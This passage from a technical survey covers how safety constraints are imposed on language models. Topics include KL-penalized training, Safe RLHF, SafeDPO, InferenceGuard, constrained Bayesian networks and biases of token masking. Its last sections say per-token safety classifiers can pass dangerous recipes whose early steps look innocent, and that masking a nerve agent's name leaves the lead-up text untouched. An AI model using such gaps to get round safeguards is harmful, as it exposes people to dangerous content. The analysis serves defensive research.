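The same dependence matters for safety across prompts, because a training run normally applies one β to all of them. The table shows how often forbidden replies occur under the tilted distribution.

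| Base model's allowed share | β = 0.218 | β = 0.145 | β = 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (ordinary prompt) | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 22 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1 (dangerous prompt) | 1 in 12 | 1 in 111 | 1 in 2,450 |

At β = 0.218, the model almost never misbehaves on ordinary prompts, but it gives a forbidden reply to one in 12 of the most dangerous requests. A conditioned model would never give a forbidden reply to either kind of request.

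With a KL penalty, the optimum always stops short of a complete ban. If the base model's allowed share is 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.92 bits at an allowed share of 0.99, 0.99 bits at 0.999, and exactly 1 bit at a complete ban. The last percentage point adds only 0.08 bits, but the divergence added per unit of reward increases without limit as the share approaches 1. For any positive β, there is therefore a point where the next small gain in reward is smaller than the increase in the KL penalty.

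All allowed outputs get the same multiplier, so the ratios between their probabilities are the same as in the base model at every β. In Dymetman's example with five outputs, the three valid ones have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and setting their target share to 0.99 raises these to 0.198, 0.436 and 0.356. Discarding the remaining 1% of invalid outputs would give exactly the conditioned model. In the ideal case, then, the strength of the penalty affects how often the model breaks the rule but not the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs.

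This depends on the reward being strictly yes or no. If a judge gives one harmless reply 0.9 and another 0.7, then at β = 0.1 training multiplies the first reply's probability relative to the second by e², or about 7.4, although the rule permits both. Many reward models give graded scores like these, and training similarly amplifies any quirk in how they score harmless replies.

### The limit as the penalty weight falls

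Dymetman proves that the tilted distribution converges to the conditioned model g as β falls to zero. The total variation distance between them is exactly the forbidden share that remains, 1 − μ. The forward KL divergence is

KL(g‖p_β) = −log μ

which is 0.0145 bits at an allowed share of 0.99, 0.0014 bits at 0.999, and zero in the limit. The reverse divergence, KL(p_β‖g), is infinite at every positive β, because p_β still gives some probability to forbidden outputs.

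Removing the KL penalty gives a different result from making it ever weaker. For any sufficiently small positive β, the conditioned model scores higher on the objective than any given alternative, including one that repeats a single permitted sentence. At β = 0, the objective measures only compliance, so all fully compliant models tie.

An ordinary language model can't skip the reward and be trained to imitate g directly with reverse KL, because softmax gives every forbidden text some probability. The error is therefore infinite whether the model breaks the rule half the time or once in a billion replies. Training works by comparing the error at slightly different settings of the weights, so it can't make progress when the error is infinite at all of them. Lowering β doesn't help, since it only moves the target p_β, for which the error is finite, closer to g.

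Forward KL has no such difficulty. It averages over the outputs of g, all of which are allowed, and softmax gives each of them a positive probability. For a trained model q with allowed share m, it splits into two parts:

KL(g‖q) = −log m + KL(g‖q restricted to allowed outputs)

The first part of the forward KL penalizes forbidden outputs, and the second penalizes changes in the ratios among allowed ones. The first penalty is only 0.0145 bits for a model that breaks the rule 1% of the time, so a low forward KL doesn't imply that violations are rare. Estimating forward KL also requires samples from g or a good approximation to it, which take a lot of compute to produce if the base model seldom complies.

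All these results assume that training can reach the target. A real network may be unable to represent p_β, and lowering β can then make the network collapse onto a few allowed outputs.

### Average harm and harm in a single reply

A yes-or-no reward counts violations, but many safety methods score their severity and limit the average score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) starts with a hard constraint. The goal is to maximize helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible reply to every prompt at or below zero. The cost model gives harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every reply, the paper replaces the constraint with a limit on the average cost.

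When the limit applies to the average over replies, very safe replies can offset dangerous ones, as in Peng and colleagues' two-prompt example. Dai and colleagues include an adjustable constant that tightens the limit, which makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out.

Training enforces the limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is too high and lowering it when the average is below the limit. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that, for a given λ, the best model gives each reply its base probability times exp((r − λc)/β), rescaled, where c is the reply's cost. Severe violations therefore lose far more probability than mild ones. At λ/β = 0.5, a cost of 2 reduces a reply's weight before rescaling to 37% of what it would otherwise be, and a cost of 20 reduces it to less than one part in 20,000.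 But if the average cost already meets the limit without a penalty, the optimal λ is zero, so the model in the two-prompt example would get no penalty for its unsafe reply.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to control the whole distribution of costs. They want the trained model's cost to be no higher than the starting model's at every percentile, so that a better average can't come with a worse worst case. In practice, their algorithm only requires the sum of the improvements across percentiles to be large enough, which, as they acknowledge, doesn't by itself prove an improvement at each one. Even the full condition is relative to the starting model, so if 1% of that model's replies are catastrophic, 1% of the trained model's replies may be too.

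*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original hard constraint and sets the reward of every unsafe reply to minus infinity. The ideal solution gives unsafe replies a probability of exactly zero and changes the probability ratios between safe replies only according to their helpfulness. This solution exists as long as the base model gives safe replies at least some minimum probability on every prompt. To approximate it, the method edits a dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. If the chosen reply is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps them, and if both are unsafe, it drops the pair. A softmax model can approach the ideal solution but not reach it, because the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe reply is infinite. The *SafeDPO* conference poster reports a safety rate of nearly 100%, "at the cost of conservativeness."

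A constraint holds *almost surely* if the probability of violating it is zero. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim for this standard without changing the model's weights. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each reply a safety budget and subtracts each token's safety cost as the model writes. Because each reply has its own budget, one user's safe reply can't make up for another's dangerous one. The costs are never negative, so later harmless text can't make up for earlier harm within a reply either.

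A reply's task cost normally measures how poorly it serves the user, but it becomes infinite if the budget runs out. The method minimizes the ordinary average of this modified cost. If even one reply in a billion exceeded the budget, the average would be infinite, so any solution with a finite average stays within the budget with probability one. The paper's theorem is based on this argument and assumes that such a solution exists.

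The working version replaces infinity with a large number and searches for a good reply instead of solving the problem exactly, whereas the theorem describes the ideal solution. It samples several continuations at a time and uses a small network to predict, from the model's internal state, which of them will finish within the budget. On a standard set of about 3,400 safety prompts, 91.04% of replies stayed within the budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% did when it was Beaver-7B-v3, which had been safety-trained. Even a perfect score on that many prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly one in 1,100.

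Ji and colleagues also tested several search methods that subtract a multiple of the safety cost from the reward, as Safe RLHF does. Some had a reasonable average cost, but all of them failed the per-reply constraint, and they were too cautious on replies that were already safe. One method that chooses a token at a time produced safe answers, but most were very short and scored poorly for helpfulness. When harm can only accumulate over a reply, a method can easily stay within the safety limit by stopping early.

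## Constraints on the distribution over weights

In the ideal cases so far, a rule about the replies to one prompt had no effect on any other prompt. When the rule applies to the model's weights, it can also affect the replies to other prompts, because the same weights produce every reply.

### Conditioning weights on behavior

To get a distribution over weights, Bayesian training multiplies a prior p(w), the plausibility of each setting w before training, by the probability that w gives to the training data D:

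p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · p(D | w)

The result is the posterior. The software predicts by averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Its prediction is uncertain where plausible settings disagree.

To condition on behavior, let h(w) be 1 if the weight setting w acts safely on every input in a specified list, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the posterior by h(w) and rescaling removes the unsafe settings, and multiplying the prior by h(w) before training gives the same result. A softer version uses a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller for worse behavior. In both versions, when a setting loses probability because of its behavior on one input, its predictions about all other inputs also count for less.

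The smallest possible example is a model with one weight, w, that predicts w · x, where w has a standard normal distribution. The constraint is that the prediction at x = 1 may not exceed 1. This removes every w above 1, which is 15.9% of the probability. Truncating the distribution this way lowers the mean of w from 0 to −0.29 and its variance from 1 to 0.63.

The prediction at x = −2 is −2w, so constraining w changes it even though no rule covers that input. Its mean rises from 0 to 0.58, its variance falls from 4 to 2.5, and it can no longer go below −2. Resampling outputs at x = 1 would have produced the same distribution at x = 1 without changing the prediction at x = −2.

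The total variation bound still holds in a weaker form. Predictions depend on the weights, so the distribution of predictions at any input can't move by more than the excluded share of the posterior, here 15.9%. But a setting of the weights counts as unsafe if it fails on any listed input, so a long list can exclude nearly all of the posterior.

The effect on the prediction at another input depends on how strongly that prediction is correlated with the constrained one. If the model also has an intercept a, with an independent standard normal distribution, the predictions at x = 1 and x = −1 are a + w and a − w. These are independent, so a rule about the first doesn't affect the second. More generally, if two jointly normal predictions have correlation r, a limit on one shifts the mean of the other by r times as many standard deviations and reduces its variance by r² times as large a fraction.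 At r = 0.1, the shift is a tenth as large and the fractional reduction in variance is a hundredth as large.

### Experiments with small Bayesian networks

*Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019) adds constraints on a network's outputs to the prior over its weights. The user specifies a range of inputs and the outputs that are forbidden there. The software samples inputs from that range, runs the network on them with a given weight setting, and multiplies the setting's prior by exp(−γv), where v measures how badly the outputs break the rule and γ sets the strictness.

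One task was to predict a person's shoulder angles a sixth of a second ahead, with a rule against positions outside the observed range of motion. The constraint reduced the probability of forbidden positions from 18.4% to less than 0.001%. The typical test error rose by two-thirds and the log-likelihood of the test data fell from 101 to −684, although the paper describes predictive performance as similar. Log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the constrained network was much worse at expressing its uncertainty, as well as less accurate. The test was small, with 142 data points.

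In a second task, the network predicted whether intensive-care doctors should treat a patient's low blood pressure, and the rule required treatment below a certain pressure. When the researchers removed the training cases that the rule covered, the constraint cut violations from 11.7% to 3.9%. When they left those cases in, violations barely changed, because the data outweighed the prior. With a strict h(w) of zero, no amount of data could have outweighed the prior.

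The follow-up, Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, covers three more datasets, and the effect on accuracy depends on whether the rule agrees with the data:

- In another intensive-care task, the rules required treatment for two combinations of abnormal test results. Violations fell from 78.3% to 13.6% on inputs sampled from the constrained region, while test accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.6%.
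- On a credit dataset, a rule in favor of young borrowers left accuracy about the same (89.0% before, 89.5% after).
- On criminal-risk scores, a fairness rule contradicted the labels. The shares of Black and other defendants rated high-risk went from 35.5% and 10.8% to 33.5% and 30.6%. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 70.8%, as one would expect when the labels themselves are biased.

Both papers show the effect on uncertainty with a toy example in which the output had to lie between 2.5 and 3 for inputs between −0.3 and 0.3. The constrained network's uncertainty shrank to fit the allowed output range, and in the 2020 version it matched the unconstrained network's everywhere except near those inputs. But the curve that generated the 2019 training points is only about 1 for those inputs, so the constraint made the network confident and wrong there.

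The effect probably stayed local because predictions for distant inputs depend largely on different hidden units, each of which responds only to a limited range of its input. In the one-weight model, every prediction depends on the same weight.

*Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) puts the rules into the training objective instead, using posterior regularization. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimizes KL(q‖prior) minus the log-likelihood of the data averaged over q. The method also requires the average rule violation under q to be zero, so q can give no probability to weights that break the rules. Training gradually raises the penalty on whichever rules the network still breaks.

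They tested this on a curve, with training data covering only about the first two-thirds of the range. The rules set a lower and an upper bound and required the curve to keep rising. The unconstrained network broke the upper bound at 77 of 200 test points, while the constrained network broke none of the rules. Constraining the network reduced mean squared error from 0.232 to 0.0052 and the spread of predictions from 0.059 to 0.040. The best of six attempts using hand-chosen penalties in the prior, as in the method of Yang and colleagues, had an error of 0.0083 and still broke one of the rules at 83 points. Accuracy improved so much because the rules were true of the curve and supplied information where there was no data.

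Results on real aircraft landings were more mixed. Huang and colleagues predicted the last 15 seconds of each flight, with penalties for implausible altitudes, speeds and positions. Overall, squared error fell by 6% and the spread of predictions by 28%. For heading, the error rose very slightly while the spread fell by 23%, so the network became more confident about heading without becoming more accurate. A combined score for accuracy and uncertainty improved overall, mostly because of the other variables.

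In *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026) required a network's outputs in a battery experiment to satisfy a voltage law and an energy balance, up to a tolerance that the network learned. The network's uncertainty intervals narrowed and still contained 99% of the test values, the same share as without the constraints. These gains are little evidence of how a safety rule would affect accuracy or calibration, because the constraints, like the rules for the curve, describe facts about the world, which a safety rule often doesn't.

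All these networks are small. In the two studies by Yang and colleagues, they range from a single layer of 10 units to two layers of 200, and even at that scale the larger experiments approximate the posterior with a few dozen weight settings. No one samples a full posterior for a frontier language model. Fine-tuning such a model also changes weights that many prompts share, so side effects can arise in the same way, but we can't infer from these experiments how large they would be.

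### Truncating, projecting and relaxing

Truncating a posterior, as in the one-weight example, is simple to define but often impractical. Yang and colleagues tried it on a network that was not allowed to output values between 1 and 2.5 over a range of inputs. All 100 weight settings drawn from the ordinary posterior broke the rule somewhere. When they added a penalty to the prior, only 4% did, so discarding the failures became practical. Cutting off the prior sharply would also work in theory, but they describe it as numerically unstable, particularly for gradient-based methods.

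Projection keeps every draw of the weights and moves each unsafe one to the nearest allowed point. Relaxation keeps unsafe weights but makes them less likely the further they are from the allowed set. *Bayesian Constraint Relaxation* (Duan, Young and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the posterior by exp(−d/λ), where d measures distance from the allowed set. *Distance-to-Set Priors and Constrained Bayesian Inference* (Presman and Xu, 2022) uses exp(−ρd²/2), which is smoother at the boundary.

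The table applies these methods to the one-weight model, with ρ = 10 for relaxation.

| Method | Share of settings that break the rule | Mean of w | Variance of w | Mean prediction at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 15.9% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncation | 0 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Projection | 0 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Relaxation | 8.0% | −0.17 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Projection and truncation both achieve perfect compliance, but projection disturbs the input the constraint doesn't mention less than a third as much as truncation does. Like censoring at a cutoff, projection moves unsafe settings only as far as the limit. This leaves 15.9% of the settings exactly at the limit, with no margin for error.

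Truncation, projection and relaxation are each optimal by a different measure. Truncation, like any exact conditioning, gives the allowed distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. Astfalck, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Projection for Inference in Constrained Spaces*, prove that the projected posterior is the closest in Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move. Presman and Xu show that relaxation gives the distribution closest to the original in KL divergence for a chosen average squared distance from the allowed set. They also prove that the relaxed distribution converges to the truncated posterior as ρ grows.

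Astfalck and colleagues compared truncation and projection on a table of outcomes for patients with brain hemorrhages, assuming that higher doses never make outcomes worse. In 1,000 simulated datasets, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 95.2% of the time with projection and 88.4% with truncation. For one of the table's 20 probabilities, the intervals from truncation contained the true value only 51% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the algorithm they used for truncation, which explored the allowed set slowly.

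Projection would be harder to apply to a deep network. The theory assumes that every point has a single nearest allowed point, which is guaranteed under the usual distance measures if the allowed set is convex. There is no reason to expect the weight settings that make a network behave safely to form a convex set. Nearby settings can also produce very different behavior, so the nearest safe setting may not be the one that changes behavior least.

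### Many constraints on correlated weights

Truncation has a further problem when a rule restricts many weights at once. Suppose a model has N weights, each with a standard normal distribution, and a rule requires all of them to be zero or more. If the weights are independent, the rule has the same effect on each one whatever N is. Each weight's mean rises from 0 to 0.80, even though the allowed share of the probability, 1/2ᴺ, shrinks quickly as N grows.

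Now let every pair of weights have a correlation of 0.5. Each weight can then be written as (c + eᵢ)/√2, where c is common to all of them, eᵢ belongs to one weight, and all these parts are independent standard normals. The weights are all non-negative only when c is at least as large as every −eᵢ, which makes it the largest of N + 1 independent standard normals. That happens with probability 1/(N + 1), far more often than in the independent case. But the common part is now the maximum of a large group, so it pulls every weight away from zero:

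| Number of weights | Allowed share | Mean of each weight after truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 2.29 |

The chance that a given weight lies within 0.1 of zero falls from 8% with one weight to about 0.4% with 100. The joint density still peaks where all the weights are zero, but very little of the probability is near that point.

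Zhou, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Mass-shifting phenomenon of truncated multivariate normal priors*, prove a general version for a sequence of weights, each correlated with its neighbors. If the correlations are strong enough (above 0.5 when they are all equal), the probability that a weight lies within any fixed distance of zero approaches zero as the number of correlated neighbors grows.

The problem was found while fitting curves that were never allowed to fall. The true curve was flat for the first 60% of its range and then rose, and a flat stretch requires many coefficients close to zero. The truncated posterior made the curve rise where it should have been flat, and its 95% intervals did not contain the true curve over a substantial part of the range. Using 250 coefficients instead of 50 made the bias worse. The bias arose because the constraint made curves like the true one improbable,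 even though the model allowed them.

Adding scale factors that can shrink individual coefficients toward zero largely fixed the bias. Zhou and colleagues also note that projection and relaxation avoid it. In the example with correlated weights, projection replaces each negative weight with zero, so every weight has a mean of 0.40 regardless of N.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety rule that covers many prompts. Suppose a model's harm scores on 100 prompts vary across plausible weight settings like the correlated weights above, and a rule requires every score to be below its average. After truncation, the typical score is 1.79 standard deviations below the limit, compared with 0.80 for a rule covering one prompt. Each added prompt makes the model more cautious on all the others, even though each prompt's limit stays the same. If lower harm scores also mean less detailed answers, the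 model loses more detail than any single limit requires.

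## Why blocking tokens one at a time gives a different distribution

Developers can't condition the weights of a large language model, so those who need a guarantee usually enforce the rule on the text as the model writes it. Token masking is the standard method because it is fast and blocks every forbidden token. But it doesn't reproduce the conditioned model's distribution, because a mask depends only on whether a partial text can still end in an allowed way and ignores how likely the model is to end it that way.

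### Where the bias comes from

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that writes five binary digits. Each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The rule allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Conditioning on the rule gives each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17.

A mask allows either first digit because both can begin an allowed string, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the result has to be 00000. That string has probability 1/2, while each of the other allowed strings has probability 1/32. The base model gives 00000 and 10000 the same probability, but masking makes 00000 sixteen times as likely as 10000.

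The missing ingredient is *future validity*, the probability that a partial output, continued by the base model, ends in the allowed set. In the example it is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. With Φ for future validity, the conditioned model follows a partial output s with token t with probability

g(t | s) = p(t | s) · Φ(s followed by t) / Φ(s)

For a first digit of 0, this gives (1/2 · 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Masking treats every nonzero Φ as 1. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that masking is exact at a given step only if every token the mask allows has the same future validity.

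Compared with conditioning, masking favors the outputs that required the most blocking. Let Lₜ be the share of the model's probability that the mask leaves at step t. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every allowed output by 1/Z, where Z is the base model's allowed mass. Masking multiplies it by 1/(L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ), which differs from one output to another. For 00000, the mask leaves half the probability at each of the last four steps, so the factor is 16, while for strings that start with 1 it is 1.

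Masking tokens one at a time can change which answer is most likely. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain et al., 2025) gives the example of a customer who wants soccer shoes from a shop that lists only "used soccer shoes", "soccer gloves" and "used shirts". The base model gives "used soccer shoes" a probability of 32.4% and "soccer gloves" 6%. But 60% of its answers start with "soccer", usually followed by "shoes". The shop doesn't list "soccer shoes", so the mask forces the model to write "gloves" instead. With masking, the model recommends gloves 60% of the time and used soccer shoes 36%. Conditioned on the shop's list, it would recommend gloves at most 16% of the time.

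Banning a word has a similar effect. In the earlier malaria example, conditioning cut the share of texts with an opening about mosquitoes from 2% to about 1%. Masking leaves it at 2%, because it blocks nothing until "malaria" would be the next word. A text that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" must then continue with another disease or something less sensible. Similarly, masking the name of a nerve agent would leave the model just as likely to begin the explanation that leads up to it.

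Requiring a word can go wrong in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text to contain "amazing" and tried a sampler that lets the model write freely, then adds the word at the end if it hasn't appeared. The KL divergence from the conditioned model to this sampler was 6.06 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 6.07 for the unconstrained model. Forcing the word made every text comply but brought the distribution almost no closer to the conditioned model's.

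### How large the error can be

Since no Lₜ is above 1, masking never makes an allowed output less likely than it was in the base model. The total variation distance between the masked and conditioned models is therefore at most the excluded mass, 1 − Z, and the KL divergence from the conditioned model to the masked one is at most −log Z. In the five-digit example, the total variation distance is 0.44, just under the limit of 0.47. If a rule excludes 1% of the probability on some prompt, this distance is at most 0.01 on that prompt.

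When a rule excludes nearly everything, these limits allow almost any error. Ye and colleagues prove that for every excluded mass, there is a model and an allowed set for which the KL divergence is at least on the order of −log Z. Other models may have a much smaller divergence.

Nie and colleagues measured the gap between masking and conditioning for Qwen3-8B on sets small enough to enumerate. For strings of matched brackets up to 16 characters long, the total variation distance was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. This is an extreme case, because the unmasked model wrote an allowed string only about once in ten million attempts. For sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. In a toy model, bracket strings averaged 5.85 characters under masking and 2.77 under conditioning.

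Some masks also let the model reach dead ends. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) discusses a rule that no word may exceed five characters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not broken the rule, but it has no good way to continue.

Length limits cause a related failure, since a model writing JSON can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, found that nearly 5% of masked JSON outputs were invalid with a 128-token limit. A stricter mask that also checks whether a valid ending fits in the remaining space eliminated these failures and took only 2% longer per token, but it still doesn't account for how likely each ending is.

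### Why no efficient model can always match the target

Computing future validity exactly would remove the bias, but Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even if the base model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution.

Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there is an efficient autoregressive model and an efficiently checkable rule such that conditioning the model on the rule gives a distribution no efficient autoregressive model can match. Efficient here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can efficiently check.

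The proof uses texts that contain a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution. One such puzzle is "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)". Setting x₁, x₂ and x₃ to true, true and false solves it, while false, true and false does not. The base model gives every pair of puzzle and proposed solution some probability, and the rule allows only the pairs where the solution works. The conditioned model therefore generates only puzzles that have a solution.

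Suppose an efficient autoregressive model matched this distribution. Multiplying its token probabilities would give the probability that a text opens with a given puzzle, and that probability would be above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This would be an efficient way to decide whether a puzzle is solvable, and no such way exists unless P = NP.

The argument also covers models with an efficient mask, so it doesn't rely only on softmax never reaching zero. But it concerns exact matches in a constructed case, and an efficient model may still come close. An exact match is easy when the rule only fixes the opening of a text, because ordinary generation from that opening gives the conditioned model. Kim and colleagues know of no exact method for a simple word ban on a neural language model, though one exists for older models that look back only a few words.

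### Training an approximation and then filtering it

GUARD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, trains a model q to imitate the conditioned model g and then resamples from q until an output passes. With q′ for the filtered version of q and A for the share of q's outputs that pass,

KL(g‖q) = KL(g‖q′) − log A

This is the earlier split of forward KL into two parts. KL(g‖q′) is the error that remains after filtering, and −log A is the log of the average number of draws needed per accepted output, 1/A. Neither part can be negative, so training that lowers KL(g‖q) limits both.

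When Gemma-2B had to produce text containing the word "amazing", GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, so each accepted text took 2.4 draws on average. The remaining divergence was 0.633 nats. In a second task, a small model had to give stories with sad openings a happy final sentence, and acceptance rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. GUARD needs a separate training run for each rule, which used 800,000 samples in the first task.

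Asking for the word or the happy ending in the prompt and then filtering the results requires no training. It also gave a higher acceptance rate than the base model, but the accepted texts were more alike, as the table shows (lower numbers mean more variety).

| | Conditioned model | GUARD | Prompt and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing": overlap in five-word sequences | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
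| "Amazing": similarity of meaning | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Happy endings: overlap in five-word sequences | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
| Happy endings: similarity of meaning | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

Every text in all three columns satisfies the constraint. The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the start of the text, and its stories turned cheerful too early, whereas the conditioned model spread the word fairly evenly.

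### Correcting masked samples

Other methods keep the base model and correct the output of masking. The exact correction is the product L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ, which is available for every masked sample. Ye and colleagues accept each sample with probability equal to this product and otherwise draw again. In the five-digit example, they would keep 00000 one time in 16 and always keep any other string, which restores each string's probability to 1/17.

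However, the overall acceptance rate is then 17/32, the same as with plain resampling, so exact sampling still takes an average of 1/Z draws, which is often too many. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama-3.1-8B for SQLite test files, and only 2 of 500 satisfied their grammar. Ye and colleagues therefore cap the number of draws. If they reach the cap, they draw a new batch and choose from it in proportion to the products, which only approximates the correct distribution.

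Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain, which improves one sample in steps. The chain starts with a masked output, cuts it at a random point, and uses masking to write a new ending. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the base model is to write each version and how likely the procedure is to propose it. In the simplest variant, every proposal is a completely new masked output. In the five-digit example, this variant always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step and to 5.9% after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

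On real grammars, ten steps of this variant reduced KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking. Variants that kept part of the old text reduced it about twofold. The model rewrites at least part of the output at each step, so ten steps can take about ten times as much computation as masking.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* extends several partial outputs at once. After each token, the software multiplies the weight of each partial output by Lₜ, the share of probability that the mask left. It periodically drops outputs with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. In the five-digit example, a string that begins with 0 loses half its weight at each later step, so most copies are dropped before they are finished. The output distribution approaches that of the conditioned model as the number of partial outputs grows. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential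 Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number needed for a good approximation can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the masked model.

Masking is slow when each check takes a long time, because the software has to check every token in the vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues draw a token first and check only that one. If it fails, they remove it and draw again. This gives the same distribution as masking and typically takes two or three checks. On a pattern-matching task, their method took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.91 for full masking.

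Lₜ can't be computed exactly without checking the whole vocabulary, so Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing to sample until they find a second allowed token. They subtract from one the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first allowed token, then divide the result by one plus the total number of rejections. This estimate is correct on average, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo to work. They call the method *adaptive weighted rejection sampling*.

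### Estimating future validity

Another approach is to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid output and adjust its probability accordingly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues describe adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), which starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample reveals an invalid continuation. The estimates become exact in the limit, but this can take thousands of samples, and until then they can be badly skewed. After 100 SQLite samples, ASAp was further from the conditioned model than masking was.

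Özgü and colleagues learn the estimates in advance. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and label every token by whether the finished output was valid. They then train a small model to predict this label from the next token and the parser's state, which masking software already tracks. Training takes at most five minutes. The table gives averages for Mistral-7B over 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, with ASAp limited to 100 samples per grammar.

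| Method | KL from conditioned model | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| Learned estimate, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| Learned estimate, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| Learned estimate, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it avoided the long outputs that masking can force. The KL figures cover only valid outputs that the base model produced in 1,000 draws, so they exclude any probability a method gives to other outputs. The results were less clear on four database queries, and masking was the most accurate method on one. ASAp averaged 80 seconds per query, compared with under 5 for the other methods.

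Dang and colleagues train a *hidden Markov model*, a much simpler type of sequence model, to imitate the language model. Future validity is easy to compute exactly for this model if the rule can be expressed as a finite set of states and transitions. They use the result to guide sequential Monte Carlo. Each token took 3 to 10 times as long to generate as it did without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

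### Whether a closer match gives better answers

Matching the conditioned model more closely should improve accuracy only if the base model tends to assign higher probability to correct answers. Loula and colleagues tested this with Llama models on four tasks. On a representative problem from each task, correcting for the bias brought the output distribution significantly closer to the target.

When the only constraint was a grammar, correcting the weights helped modestly. It raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9% to 59.7% and the average drug-likeness score of generated molecules from 0.189 to 0.228. On a third task, inferring an agent's goal, accuracy did not change significantly (8.6% before and 8.3% after). The correlation between an answer's weight and its score was 0.81 for database queries but only 0.14 for goal inference, which may explain the difference. Correction never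 reduced accuracy significantly. Adding checks that the grammar could not express, such as simulating a plan, usually helped much more.

Lipkin and colleagues found larger gains with five partial outputs. Accuracy rose from 78% to 90% on JSON and from 18% to 53% on goal inference, while running times roughly tripled. In both tasks, the mask sometimes allowed beginnings with no valid ending, so part of the improvement came from avoiding these. Where the mask was exact, correction did not change accuracy.

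Software testing depends more on variety. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used 100 generated files as starting points for an automatic tester of SQLite. In an hour, it reached 28.3% of the program's branches with files from masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best Markov chain. But among the Markov chain variants, those closest to the conditioned model had slightly lower coverage than the rest. The conditioned model is a reasonable target for this task but not necessarily the best one.

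These studies compare ways of sampling under the same rule. Whether output formats themselves reduce accuracy is a separate question, with its own experiments.

### When a classifier replaces the parser

A parser can determine whether a partial program can still become a valid one. The same test is nearly useless for harm, because almost any dangerous opening can still end harmlessly if the model breaks off and refuses. A mask that blocked only openings with no possible harmless ending would let most of a dangerous recipe through. A developer can instead run a safety classifier on the partial text and block tokens that raise its score too far, but the score only estimates whether the finished text will be safe. The classifier may block a safety lecture that opens by describing a poison, or pass a dangerous recipe whose early steps look innocent.

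Several of the repairs also need a formal rule. Özgü and colleagues' learned estimates use the parser's state, and Dang and colleagues' method needs a rule with a finite set of states. Resampling and GUARD need only a pass-or-fail check on the finished text, and sequential Monte Carlo can use a classifier's score as an additional weight.

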